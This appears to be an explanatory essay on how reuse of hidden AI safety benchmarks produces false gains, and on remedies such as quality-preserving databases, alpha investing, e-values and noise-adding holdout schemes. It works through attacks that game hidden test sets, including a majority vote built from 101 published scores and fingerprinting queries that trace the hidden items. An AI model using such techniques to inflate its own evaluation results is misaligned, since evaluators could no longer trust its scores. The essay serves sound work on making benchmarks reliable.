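# Quality-preserving databases and the reuse of shared AI safety benchmarks

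## How a shared hidden test set produces gains that are not real

Developers of AI systems measure progress on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. When many developers test on the same set for months or years, some of the improvements they report are due to luck, and some arise because models are gradually fitted to that set. Statisticians face the same problem with public research databases that many groups query independently, such as Stanford University's collection of HIV data. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (Aharoni and Rosset, 2013) describes one remedy, the quality-preserving database (QPD), which charges users for tests and spends the proceeds on new data. Whether a QPD would suit current AI safety benchmarks depends first on how the false improvements arise.

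### A leaderboard with hidden items

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit association MLCommons, is an example in use. Its official test has 12,000 English prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards such as violent crimes, privacy, and suicide and self-harm (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). MLCommons gives the prompts to a chatbot, a panel of AI models judges whether each response breaks the rules, and the share of violating responses determines a grade from Poor to Excellent. MLCommons publishes the results but keeps the official prompts confidential. AILuminate is therefore a held-out benchmark, meaning that developers can't see the test items.

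The 12,000 prompts are a sample meant to represent all the dangerous requests that people might type. A model's population score is the score it would get on the whole distribution of tasks that the test items came from. Its test score is the score it got on the items the operator drew. A false gain is a reported improvement in the test score without an improvement in the population score.

Such gains can easily occur when failures are rare. AILuminate's top grade, Excellent, requires that at most 0.1% of responses violate the rules, or one of the 1,000 responses in a single hazard category. A chatbot with a true violation rate of 0.2% would still show at most one violation in about 41% of random draws of 1,000 prompts, even with a perfect judge. Its developer could retrain it without making it safer and still see its grade in that category rise to Excellent by chance.

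(The judge is not perfect. Ghosh and colleagues rank its errors as a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of prompts, and no rule about reusing prompts will repair it.)

### The best of a hundred equal models

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces false gains to three sources: picking the best of many noisy scores, testing many times, and adapting later models to earlier scores. The first two would cause errors even if every test used fresh items, but adaptation causes errors only when tests reuse the same items.

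The effect of selection is the easiest to quantify. Suppose a hundred models all have a population score of 80%, and each takes a test of 1,000 items. The standard error of one score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so most scores will fall between 77% and 83%. But people look mainly at the top of a leaderboard, and the highest of a hundred independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard errors above the mean. The top model will therefore score about 83.2% on average, some 3 points too high, even though it is no better than the others.

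The excess grows slowly with the number of competitors, and would be about 4 points with a thousand equal models. Adding test items also reduces it slowly. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving the excess takes four times as many items.

The calculation assumes that the models make mistakes independently. In practice, models tend to fail on the same items, so a test set that happens to be easy raises all their scores together, and chance separates the scores less. If any two of the hundred models were both right or both wrong on 90% of the items, compared with 68% for independent mistakes, the winner's expected excess would fall from 3.2 points to about 1.8.

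Agreement on that scale is realistic. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet and found that pairs agreed on 85% of images on average, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. The evidence for language models is less direct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports, from leaderboards of 349 and 71 models, that two models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Both findings concern which wrong answer the models gave, whereas the winner's excess depends on which questions they got wrong. Stronger evidence comes from a majority vote of 15 models on the Colombian test, which scored 84.3%, below the best single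 model's 90.5%. That would be unlikely if the models failed on different questions.

As expected, the excess on real leaderboards is smaller than the textbook figure. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined SWE-bench Verified, where 173 entries had attempted 500 programming tasks and two leaders were tied at 79.2%. If all 173 had been equally good and independent, the leaders' scores would have been almost 5 points too high. By repeatedly redrawing the tasks and re-ranking the entries, Xu and colleagues estimated the excess at only 0.9 points. It is smaller because most entries are too weak to win by luck and the strong ones share mistakes. Even so, it is larger than 7 of the 13 rises in the leaderboard's top score during 2025. Hiding the tasks does not remove the excess, because it comes from the sampling of tasks.

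### Counting false discoveries

Repetition is a separate problem from selection, which affects how large the winner's score looks. When an operator judges one submission after another, wrong verdicts accumulate, and statisticians have several measures for this.

Suppose a developer claims that a new model beats an established score of 80%. The null hypothesis is that the model's population score is no higher than 80%. Rejecting the null hypothesis is called a discovery, and rejecting it when it is true is called a false discovery. The significance level is the probability, fixed in advance, of declaring an effect when there is none. With a significance level of 5% and 1,000 test items, the operator should accept the claim only if the model scores above about 82.1%, because a model with a population score of exactly 80% would score that high one time in twenty. Power is the probability of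 detecting a real effect of a given size. A model with a population score of 83% would exceed the 82.1% threshold about 78% of the time, which is the test's power to detect a 3-point gain.

Three further measures describe a whole series of tests. V is the number of false discoveries, and R is the total number of discoveries.

- The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that V is at least one.
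- The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of V/R, counted as zero when there are no discoveries.
- The marginal false discovery rate (mFDR) is the expected value of V divided by the expected value of R plus a constant, which Aharoni and Rosset usually set at one minus the permitted error rate, so 0.95 for a rate of 5%.

Now suppose a hundred developers each submit one model. Twenty of the models are truly 3 points better than the established score, and the other eighty equal it. The right-hand column below shows what happens when the operator divides the 5% significance level by a hundred (the Bonferroni correction). The figures are calculated as if the tests were independent.

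| | Each test at 5% | Each test at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Power against a 3-point gain | 78% | 16% |
| Real gains found, out of 20 | about 16 | about 3 |
| FWER | 98% | 4% |
| FDR | 20% | 1% |
| mFDR | 19% | 1% |

The loose level makes at least one false discovery nearly certain. The strict one prevents that, and misses five real gains in every six.

Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) is less strict than controlling the family-wise error rate (FWER) when real gains are common, since a few errors among many discoveries may be tolerable. When there are no real gains, it is just as strict. *False discovery and differential privacy* points out that if every null hypothesis is true, even one discovery makes the share of false discoveries 100%.

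FDR and mFDR are almost equal in the table, but they can differ widely. Suppose a benchmark yields one false discovery in half of all years and 99 real discoveries in the other half. Its FDR is 50%, but its mFDR is about 1% because the years with 99 discoveries dominate the average. Foster and Stine therefore call mFDR the weaker criterion in *Alpha-Investing*, and an operator who adopts it can infer little from it about any one year.

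Sun and colleagues observed the effects in both columns of the table in an experiment. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a data-classification program, and the researchers used the same 2,000 examples to decide which change to keep. When they kept the best-scoring change, they accepted about 390 changes over 30 runs, 75 of which brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples. When they divided a 5% significance level across all 1,600 possible tests in a run, the false acceptances disappeared, but the average improvement fell from 7.0 points to 2.4.

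### Why earlier scores spoil later ones

An adaptive query is a submission chosen in light of earlier results from the same test set. Almost every submission a developer makes after the first is adaptive. The usual argument for trusting a test score shows why this matters.

That argument is a concentration bound. For a model fixed before anyone draws the test items, the probability that its test score misses its population score by more than τ is at most 2·exp(−2τ²n), where n is the number of items. With 1,000 items and a τ of 5 points, the bound is 1.3%. For several models, one adds up the bounds for each model. With 102 models, one can be 95% confident that no score is off by more than 6.4 points, and with 10,000 models the margin is only 8.0 points. The margin grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models, so reuse seems to add very little error.

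Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a developer who knows nothing about the subject submits 101 models. Each model answers by an arbitrary fixed rule, such as one based on the letters in the question. All have a population score of 50%, and their test scores scatter around that. The developer then submits one more model, which reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 101. On the test questions, each vote is now right a little over 51% of the time on average. These small advantages add up, so the combined model scores about 60% on the test, though it would score 50% on new questions.

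The test items never left the server, and the developer saw only 101 published scores. The last score is still 10 points too high, which exceeds the bound of 6.4 points for 102 models.

The bound is sound, but it no longer applies, because it assumes the model was chosen without regard to the draw of items, and the developer used the scores to find the combination this draw happened to favour. Extending the bound to cover all 2¹⁰¹ possible combinations gives a margin of about 19 points, and the observed error falls within it. Mania and colleagues generalise this count. A developer who sees exact scores on n items could arrive at any of (n+1)^(k−1) models over k rounds, so the margin grows roughly as √(k/n), compared with √(log k / n) for models fixed in advance.

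Few developers would do anything so crude, but ordinary model development is a mild form of the same procedure. Developers keep the changes that raised the score, drop those that lowered it and merge the ones they kept.

Adaptation also undermines the error measures. As Aharoni and Rosset state, the procedures that control FWER or mFDR over a stream of tests require each test to keep its significance level whatever the outcomes of the earlier tests. The voting model violates this condition, because it would pass a test of whether it scores above 50% almost every time, even though the test's nominal level is 5%. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) concludes that such procedures do not suit a setting that places no restrictions on the analyst.

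How much adaptation adds to false gains in everyday use is a separate question. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, dividing the significance level across all the tests corrected for selection and repetition but not for adaptation, yet no false change passed.

### Hidden and downloadable test sets

This bookkeeping requires someone to count the tests, so only a hidden test set can have a test budget. When the items are kept on a server, every evaluation passes through the operator, who can log it, refuse it, charge for it or decide how much of the result to release. If anyone can download the items, a developer can try ten thousand variants in private and publish one, and the operator will never learn of the others. The items may also end up in training data, which is a separate and worse problem.

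Some existing benchmarks make their test data public, and others keep it hidden. The survey by Truong, Wang and colleagues, *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, reports that Stanford's HELM publishes all its prompts, while Scale AI does not disclose the datasets behind its SEAL leaderboards. The US standards agency NIST has long tested face-recognition software on data that vendors never see.

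AILuminate has some of each. Besides the official prompts, it has a practice set of another 12,000, drawn at random from the same pool. A tenth of the practice set is public, and developers can request the rest. They can adapt to the practice prompts as often as they like without using up the official ones, and a model merely fitted to the practice set should do worse on the official test. Developers have to apply to MLCommons through a form for an official test of their own system, so someone could count the applications.

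A hidden test set can still leak. To test a commercial model, the operator usually has to send the prompts to the company that runs it, and Truong and colleagues warn that the company may log them. MLCommons keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set, partly to watch for signs of overfitting.

The operator of a hidden safety benchmark must try to keep false gains rare and still leave later developers enough statistical power to prove real ones, without controlling who adapts to whose results. It could charge for each test and buy new items with the proceeds, as a QPD does. It could also restrict feedback, so that developers learn too little from each result to fit their models to the items. Or it could accept reuse as mostly harmless, a view that draws on studies of past competitions such as *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil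 and colleagues.

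## The case for charging for each test: how a quality-preserving database works

Every test on a shared database uses up part of the error that its whole community of users can tolerate, so people who test early leave less for those who come later. In *The quality preserving database*, Aharoni, Neuvirth and Rosset (2011) proposed a quality-preserving database (QPD), in which each user pays for enough new samples to make up for that loss. They worked the idea out for HIV research.

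### Why late users lose power

The original scheme controls the family-wise error rate (FWER) by alpha spending. The database manager starts with a stock of permitted error, called the alpha-wealth, of say 5%, and subtracts each test's significance level from it. The levels can never add up to more than 5%, so the probability of one or more false discoveries can't exceed 5%, however many tests there are.

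The drawback is that the levels have to shrink. If every test receives half of the remaining wealth, the first has a level of 2.5% and the tenth about 0.005%. A slower schedule postpones the decline but can't prevent it, and a test with a very low level has little power.

Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*, measured the loss on brain data from the Human Connectome Project. They treated the data as if 182 studies had used it in turn, each testing one behavioural measure against 68 estimates of cortical thickness. Correcting all 12,376 tests together left two findings. Correcting only within each study left 30 or 44, depending on the type of correction. Under alpha spending at half the remaining wealth, what a study could discover depended heavily on its place in the order. The studies together produced an average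 of 0.33 findings when they came in random order, and 2.58 when those with likely findings tended to come first.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that no correction can keep data freely open, preserve the incentive to share it and hold the error rate steady at the same time. A QPD gives up open access to the data, since every test has to go through the manager.

### What one user owes the next

Aharoni and Rosset explain the payment with two researchers. Researcher A wants to detect a difference of 1 unit in a quantity with a standard deviation of 10, at a significance level of 5% and with a power of 0.9. For a one-sided test, the number of samples A needs is

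(10/1)² × (1.645 + 1.282)² ≈ 857,

where 1.645 and 1.282 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to a 5% level and a power of 0.9. The database happens to hold exactly 857 samples.

However, researcher B has just run an unrelated test at a level of 0.1%. The manager can now offer A only 4.9%, which would lower A's power from 90.0% to 89.8%. To keep 90% power at that level, A would need 863 samples, six more than the database has. Because B's test caused the shortfall, B must supply the six samples or the money to collect them.

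B's six samples allow only one more test. To serve an unlimited series of users, the manager needs a pricing rule that covers everyone who might come later, and the prices must not rise as the wealth shrinks.

### How the manager sets the price

Users of a QPD specify the test statistic, the assumptions about the data, the size of the effect they hope to detect and the power they want, but not the significance level. The manager calculates the level and the price, runs the test and reports only whether the result is significant. Users never see a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as theirs if there were no effect.

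Some researchers can't specify an effect size and a power in advance. Aharoni and Rosset suggest that the manager offer them a menu, such as a power of 0.9 for free or 0.99 for $50.

The manager first turns the request into a level-sample function, L(n). L(n) is the significance level at which the test would have exactly the requested power if the database held n samples. With more samples, a test can reach the same power at a stricter level, so L(n) falls as n grows.

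Next comes the level that a payment secures. If the remaining wealth is W and the user pays for c new samples, the manager allots a level of

W(1 − q^c),

where q is a constant slightly below 1 that the manager fixes at the start. A user who pays nothing gets no level. Larger payments secure a larger share of the wealth, but never all of it.

The price is the smallest c for which the allotted level is enough to run the test:

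L(n + c) ≤ W(1 − q^c).

As c rises, the left side falls because the database is larger, and the right side rises because the user has paid more. Some value of c always satisfies the rule, so the manager never has to turn anyone away.

After the test, the wealth is W − W(1 − q^c) = Wq^c, so each new sample multiplies the wealth by q, whoever pays for it. If the database began with n₀ samples and a wealth of α, its wealth at n samples is αq^(n−n₀). The wealth keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the sum of all the tests' levels never exceeds α.

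### The price of a test on a 5,000-item benchmark

The same rule can set the charge for each test on a held-out benchmark. Suppose the benchmark has 5,000 items, and a developer wants to show that a new model beats an established one. On 20% of the items, one model is right and the other is wrong. The developer wants a power of 0.9 to detect a gain of 2 percentage points. The operator starts with a wealth of 5% and sets q at 0.9995.

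On each item, the difference between the two models is 1, 0 or −1, with a standard deviation of about √0.2, or 0.447. The level-sample function is then

L(n) = 1 − Φ(0.02√n / 0.447 − 1.282),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The operator tries increasing values of c until the level on offer reaches the level needed.

| New items (c) | Level needed, L(5,000 + c) | Level on offer, 0.05(1 − 0.9995^c) |
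|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00% | 0% |
| 400 | 2.25% | 0.91% |
| 810 | 1.67% | 1.67% |

The first test requires about 810 new items. The existing 5,000 would have been enough to run it at a level of 3%, but that would have used three-fifths of the wealth. With the new items, the test uses a third.

When a second developer makes the same request, the database holds about 5,810 items and a wealth of 3.33%. The two sides of the rule are now equal when the developer contributes about 710 new items and tests at a level of 0.99%. Each later test of this kind requires fewer new items, and the tenth requires about 315. By then the ten developers have contributed about 5,060 items in total.

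A developer who built a separate test set would need 0.2/0.02² × (1.645 + 1.282)², or about 4,280 items. Ten developers would need about 42,800 in total. Their ten separate tests, each at the 5% level, would also have a 40% chance of at least one false discovery if none of the models is really better, whereas the QPD keeps that chance below 5%.

An operator who knew that exactly ten developers would come could use fewer items than the QPD. A fixed set of 7,440 items would allow ten tests at 0.5% each, all with a power of 0.9, whereas the QPD ends up with about 10,060 items. The QPD needs the extra items because its operator doesn't know how many tests there will be. The operator also has to run the established model on every batch of new items.

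### What keeps the price bounded

One of the two properties that Aharoni and Rosset require of the prices is fairness, which means that an easier request never costs more than a harder one made at the same time. The pricing rule ensures this because a request that needs a lower level at every database size satisfies the rule at a smaller c. On the 5,000-item benchmark, a developer who wanted to detect a gain of 3 points would pay for only 11 new items.

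Stability means that each kind of request has a maximum price, which no amount of earlier testing can raise. It holds if L(n) falls at least exponentially, so that L(n) ≤ bqⁿ for some constant b. In that case, any c that satisfies

bq^(n+c) ≤ αq^(n−n₀)(1 − q^c)

is high enough. Both sides contain the factor qⁿ, which cancels:

bq^c ≤ αq^(−n₀)(1 − q^c).

The size of the database has dropped out, so the same c is enough for the first user and the thousandth.

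The level that a test needs must fall exponentially as the database grows because the wealth does too. If the level falls more slowly than the wealth, it will eventually exceed the remaining wealth, and users will then have to enlarge the database by a growing amount each time.

On the benchmark, this condition means that the number of new items required per test stays bounded only if developers test for gains above about 1.4 points. For a 2-point gain, the level needed eventually falls by about 0.1% with each new item, while the wealth falls by 0.05%. For a 1-point gain, the level needed falls by only about 0.025% per item, more slowly than the wealth. The first request for a 1-point test would require about 12,100 new items and the second about 32,000, although a separate test set would need only about 17,100.

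The operator could lower this limit by choosing a q closer to 1. With q at 0.9999, the limit would be about 0.6 points, but each new item would secure less of the wealth, and the first 2-point test would require about 1,780 new items instead of 810. The operator has to choose q before knowing what developers will ask for. A bad choice affects only how many items each test requires, since control of false discoveries doesn't depend on stability.

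### Earning permitted error back

Alpha spending only reduces the wealth. Foster and Stine's alpha investing can also increase it, because it controls the marginal false discovery rate (mFDR) instead of FWER. When the limit is on the share of discoveries that are false, each new discovery allows a little more error. The manager therefore adds 0.05 to the wealth after each discovery, and subtracts a/(1 − a), slightly more than a, after a test at level a that finds nothing.

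Aharoni and Rosset generalised this procedure so that the manager can choose the level, the fee and the reward separately, within limits that keep the mFDR under control. A very small cut in the level allows a large reward. For a fee of 1% of permitted error, for example, the manager could run a test at a level of 1.05% and add nothing after a discovery, or run it at 0.99% and add 6% after a discovery.

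The original alpha investing can't be combined with a QPD, so Aharoni and Rosset devised a variant, alpha spending with rewards. As in plain alpha spending, the manager subtracts exactly the level of each test, so the old pricing rule still works. But each discovery can add as much as 5 percentage points to the wealth, more than the 4.75% the database starts with.

They also tried a more generous version, in which the manager puts the rewards into a separate pool and gives them away. If a tenth of past tests have ended in discoveries, the next test gets a level of 0.5% (a tenth of 5%) for free while the pool lasts. Users pay only if they need a higher level.

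Aharoni and Rosset compared the three versions in 1,000 simulated runs. Each run had 100 t-tests, which look for a difference in means, with a power of 0.95 and an effect size of 0.1 standard deviations. In 90% of the tests, there was no effect. The database began with 2,000 samples, α was 5% and q was 0.999.

| Version | Error measure | False discoveries per run | Price of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
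| Alpha spending | FWER | 0.029 | Falls gradually |
| Alpha spending with rewards | mFDR | 0.063 | After 41 tests, under a third of the alpha-spending price on average |
| Rewards from a free pool | mFDR | 0.116 | Usually zero after the first discovery, and zero in every run from the 78th test on |

If the tests are one-sided, even alpha spending, the version that charges the most, requires only about 42 samples for the first test, whereas a researcher starting from nothing would need about 1,080. The only benefit of the rewards is that users are charged fewer samples. All three versions found the same real effects, 9.68 per run on average, because the manager guarantees every user the requested power.

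In return, users give up protection against even one false discovery, except when there are no real effects. A database with a hundred discoveries may contain about five false ones. In the simulation this loss was small, since even the free pool led to only about one false discovery in 85.

The simulated effects came in random order, which spread the rewards evenly. *Cost-aware Generalized α-investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Cook, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes a less even simulated series, in which nearly all of the first 100 tests had a real effect to find and 95% of the next 100 had none. A version of generalised alpha investing built up so much wealth during the first 100 tests that it produced eight false discoveries after the change.

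Statisticians call this piggybacking. Developers could cause it deliberately on a benchmark by submitting comparisons they were sure to win, such as a strong new model against a weak old one. The operator could refuse such comparisons, but would have to judge which ones were too easy.

The opposite danger is that the wealth runs out. Cook and colleagues' formulas imply that, with tests at a level of 1% and a power of 0.9, the wealth in alpha investing holds steady only if at least about 18% of the tests have a real effect to find. In a QPD with rewards, the wealth never reaches zero, but a long run of failures would push the charge for each test back up towards that of plain alpha spending.

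Cook and colleagues propose to address both dangers by setting the fee according to how likely an effect is, so that the expected change in wealth is zero whether or not the test goes ahead. Their method also chooses the sample size of each test, since data cost money. It needs an estimate of how likely each claim is to be true, which a benchmark operator would have to supply for every new model.

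### The proposed replication server for genetics

Rosset, Aharoni and Neuvirth (2014), in *Novel statistical tools for management of public databases facilitate community-wide replicability*, proposed a use for a quality-preserving database that resembles a held-out benchmark. Geneticists look for variants linked to a disease by testing about a million positions on the genome at once. Many of the results are false, so leading journals require authors to confirm their main findings on an independent set of people.

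A QPD could serve as that independent set for a whole field. Aharoni and Rosset describe how researchers on type 2 diabetes might pool money to collect genetic data from 500 patients and 500 healthy people, then keep the data hidden. Research groups would explore their own data freely. Once a group had narrowed its list to, say, ten variants, it would pay to have them tested on the hidden data. The price would be low because the group would test only ten variants, not a million.

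*Quality preserving and everlasting databases*, a 2021 retrospective by Rosset, compares three ways to confirm a finding. Researchers who collect their own new data need hundreds of samples. Public data are free, but researchers can leave failed attempts unreported, which makes the published successes misleading. With a QPD, researchers would supply fewer than five samples per confirmation, and the database manager would have a record of every attempt.

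The same division of labour would work well for AI. Developers already tune their models on practice sets, and could save the hidden items for a few claims they wanted to confirm. But they would get much less feedback than most leaderboards give now, because the manager of a QPD releases only a yes or a no.

Researchers may also dislike paying for tests or never seeing the data. Aharoni and Rosset reply that researchers already pay for laboratory work and even for publication, and that a funding agency could run the database and award tests in place of grants. Rosset still lists cultural acceptance, the quality of contributed data and gaming by users among the practical problems.

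### New samples and shared luck

A QPD treats new samples as interchangeable with old ones, so all samples, present and future, must have the same quality and come from the same distribution. Javanmard and Montanari (2017), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, call this a critical limitation. If users could contribute poor data, later users would have more samples but less statistical power than the manager had promised them.

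The versions with rewards also require each test's significance level to hold regardless of earlier results, so the results of different tests must be almost unrelated. Aharoni and Rosset expect this to be roughly true of a public database where research groups study different aspects of the data.

It is much less plausible on a benchmark, where developers compare their models with the same established model on the same items. If the established model happens to do badly on the items drawn, every challenger has an advantage. Suppose two challengers are really no better than the established model, all three models are equally similar to one another, and each test is run at the 1% level. If the first challenger passes by luck, the second has about a 13% chance of passing too. With rewards, the first false discovery would also have earned the wealth needed for the second test.

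Under plain alpha spending, the sum of the tests' significance levels limits the chance of a false discovery however the results are related, as long as nobody chose a test based on earlier results. This is a strong reason to accept the original scheme's higher prices for a benchmark on which all tests share the same items, since their results are then related.

### Later methods for a stream of tests

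Since 2013, statisticians have developed many other ways to control errors when tests arrive one at a time, some of which need weaker assumptions. Javanmard and Montanari proved that generalised alpha investing controls the ordinary false discovery rate (FDR) as well as mFDR if the tests are independent and an extra discovery never lowers the level of a later test. They also introduced LORD, a form of alpha spending with rewards in which a test's level depends on how recent the last discoveries were, and a related method called LOND. Rosset notes that LOND would also work inside a QPD, at prices between those of alpha spending with and without rewards.

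These methods can find far more effects than alpha spending in a long series of tests. In *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022) applied several of them to 172,328 tests for the effects of switching off single genes in mice. Alpha spending found 795 effects, and an improved version of LORD found 8,517. SAFFRON, which estimates how many of the tests have no effect to find, reported 14,268. Nobody knows how many of these effects are real, and the tests were not independent, so the counts show only how strict each method is.

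The advantage can disappear in a short series. Robertson and colleagues also examined seven treatments from a long-running prostate cancer trial. Alpha spending, with its budget divided over an expected 20 treatments, accepted one of the seven. SAFFRON accepted two, and the improved LORD accepted none and left a significance level of only 0.02% for the eighth treatment. A safety benchmark with a few official tests a year would be closer to this trial than to the mouse data.

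Robertson and colleagues rank shared data repositories as the hardest case for such methods, because the tests may be related in unknown ways. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) relaxes the independence requirement for tests that are positively related to nearby tests in the series. That doesn't cover a benchmark on which even tests run years apart share most of their items.

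A more general solution replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value measures evidence for an effect; it is never negative and averages at most 1 when there is no effect, so it is rarely large by chance. A test at the 1% level declares a discovery when the e-value reaches 100. *Online multiple testing with e-values* (2023) presents e-LOND, a method that controls FDR however the e-values are related to one another. That guarantee would hold even if an established model did badly by chance and all its challengers gained the same advantage.

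This generality lowers power, and *SCORE* (Kuang, Gang and Xia, 2026) recovers some of the loss. Earlier methods treat an e-value of 100 and one of 10,000 alike if both pass the threshold. Kuang and colleagues refund some or all of the fee when the evidence exceeds what the test required. In their version of e-LOND, a test at 1% with an e-value of 100.5 gets half its fee back, and one with an e-value of 101 or more gets all of it back. The refunds raise the levels of later tests, and the method still controls FDR.

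Other recent work deals with keeping track of the tests. *Sharing clinical trial data on patient level* points out that an administrator still has to keep the tests in order and assign a level to each. *Tacet* (2026) builds an alpha-investing budget into a programming language, so that software can track it during a data analysis. This would help an analyst who ran every test in that language, but it couldn't count tests that other people ran elsewhere.

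### Tests chosen in the light of earlier results

None of these methods solves adaptive queries. Rosset states that the QPD methods "do not deal with adaptive tests", and distinguishes adaptation from dependence. Two tests can be dependent, for instance because they share data, even if nobody chose one based on the other's result.

The distinction matters for the model that took a majority vote of 101 guessers. The manager of a QPD would test it at a level calculated for a model built without information from the test items, and it would almost certainly pass, though it is no better than chance. Methods that use e-values would fail in the same way. An e-value has to average at most 1 for a model that is no better than chance, but if that model was assembled from past scores on the same items, its e-value would average far more.

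A QPD makes this kind of attack harder. Users learn only whether each test was significant, which tells them much less than an exact score, and they have to pay for every answer. The new items also help, because no earlier result could have depended on them. But on the 5,000-item benchmark, the second developer's test would still include all of the first developer's items, which make up about nine-tenths of the total. The price also doesn't depend on what a developer has already learned, so one who had studied all the earlier results would pay the same as one who had seen none.

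The latest attempt to apply alpha spending to AI leaderboards has the same gap. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) divides a fixed error budget between an initial ranking of language models and an unlimited number of later additions. The guarantee requires that nobody uses the earlier test data to decide to add a model. According to the paper, this condition holds when additions follow outside events, such as the release of a new model.

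That may be true of the decision to add a model, but it is doubtful for the model itself. A developer who has watched the leaderboard for a year may have built the new release around what did well on it. The paper's experiments don't test this, since they use the whole error budget on the initial ranking.

Rosset later helped to design a scheme that prices adaptive queries too, the everlasting database.

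## Pricing that allows for adaptive users: the everlasting database

The everlasting database is a scheme for paid testing in which published scores stay accurate even when queries are adaptive. *The Everlasting Database* (Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) keeps the central idea of the QPD, that users pay for new samples, but gives users an estimate of a model's population score instead of a verdict on significance. The manager fixes a margin of error, τ, at the start, and with high probability every answer the database ever gives is within τ of the population score.

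### What adaptive queries cost in data

If nobody adapts, the concentration bound applies, and the number of items needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, M. For 95% confidence that no score is off by more than 2 percentage points, a benchmark needs about 10,400 items to score 100 models and about 16,100 to score 10,000.

That bound doesn't hold when users adapt. The simplest remedy is to use new items for every query, but that takes about a million items for 100 queries and about 161 million for 10,000. Adding a little random noise to each score works better, because the number of items needed then grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries. Going from 100 adaptive queries to 10,000 then takes about ten times as many items.

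No practical method can do much better than √M in the worst case. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved the first limit of this kind by describing an analyst who works out which items are in a hidden sample from query answers alone. The attack uses a watermarking technique that lets a film studio mark each customer's copy so that, if some customers merge their copies into a pirated version, the studio can still trace one of them. The hidden items correspond to the pirates, and the manager's answers correspond to the pirated film. As long as the answers are accurate, the analyst can trace one item from them, leave it out of later queries, and trace the next. Once the analyst knows nearly all the items, they can easily construct a query that the manager will get badly wrong.

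Hardt and Ullman's analyst needs about n³ queries to defeat a sample of n items. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) reduced this to about n². Its attack works the way a television company might cut off pirates one at a time while a series is still running, so that it doesn't have to start again after each one. Since about n² adaptive queries can defeat n items, a sample needs at least about √M items to withstand M adaptive queries.

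Both proofs rely on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also require that the possible items vastly outnumber those in the sample, which is true of text prompts. The analyst in the proofs knows the distribution the items come from and tries to break the system. Ordinary developers may do far less harm, but a guarantee for every user must also cover such an analyst.

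Some leaderboards avoid the √M cost by publishing only the best score so far. However, *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that the cost returns if users can weight several criteria as they like and ask for the best score under each weighting. The number of criteria needed for this grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions. This matters for safety benchmarks, which often report a score for each type of hazard.

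### How noise protects a hidden sample

The noise works by providing differential privacy, which computer scientists developed so that analysts could study personal data without learning about any one person. A procedure is differentially private if replacing any single item in the data barely changes the probability of any output.

Dwork and colleagues showed that this property also prevents overfitting. Suppose a developer builds a model from noisy scores on a hidden sample. If the manager had swapped one item for a new one from the same distribution, the developer would have built the same model with almost the same probability. So, on average, the model can't do much better on the sample than on new items. This is true however the developer uses the scores, because anything computed from differentially private answers is also differentially private.

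The protection weakens as answers accumulate. Each noisy score reveals a little about every item, and these leaks add up like random errors, so M scores reveal about √M times as much as one. Each item has less influence on the score when the sample is larger, so with the same noise, doubling the sample halves the leak. To keep the total leak constant, the sample has to grow in proportion to √M.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) introduced Thresholdout, a more efficient procedure that leaks information about the hidden data mainly when a developer has overfitted. The developer can use a training set freely, while the manager keeps a second set hidden, called the holdout. For each model, the manager compares the scores on the two sets. If they are close, the manager returns the training score, which the developer could have calculated anyway. If they are far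 apart, the manager returns the holdout score with noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. Thresholdout stops when the budget runs out. The holdout must grow with the logarithm of the total number of queries, and with roughly the square root of the number that overfit.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues tested this in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* on artificial data with 10,000 variables and random labels, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. The training set and the holdout each had 10,000 examples. A simulated analyst picked the 500 variables that seemed most strongly related to the labels, checked them against the holdout and combined them. The resulting classifier scored 63% on the holdout. When the analyst could reach the holdout only through Thresholdout, this overfitting disappeared. In a second run, where 20 of the variables did predict the label, the analyst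 still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

In both runs, Dwork and colleagues used settings lower than their proof requires. The procedure may therefore work with less data than the theory suggests, although two runs on artificial data are weak evidence for that.

### One validation round

Thresholdout comes to an end when its budget does. The everlasting database avoids this by working in rounds, each with its own data. At the start of a round, the manager has two hidden samples, S and T, of n items each, and treats every model in the same way:

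1. The manager scores the model on S and on T.
2. If the two scores differ by no more than τ/2, the manager publishes the score on S plus random noise of at most τ/4.
3. If they differ by more, or if the round has reached its maximum number of queries, the round halts before the manager answers.

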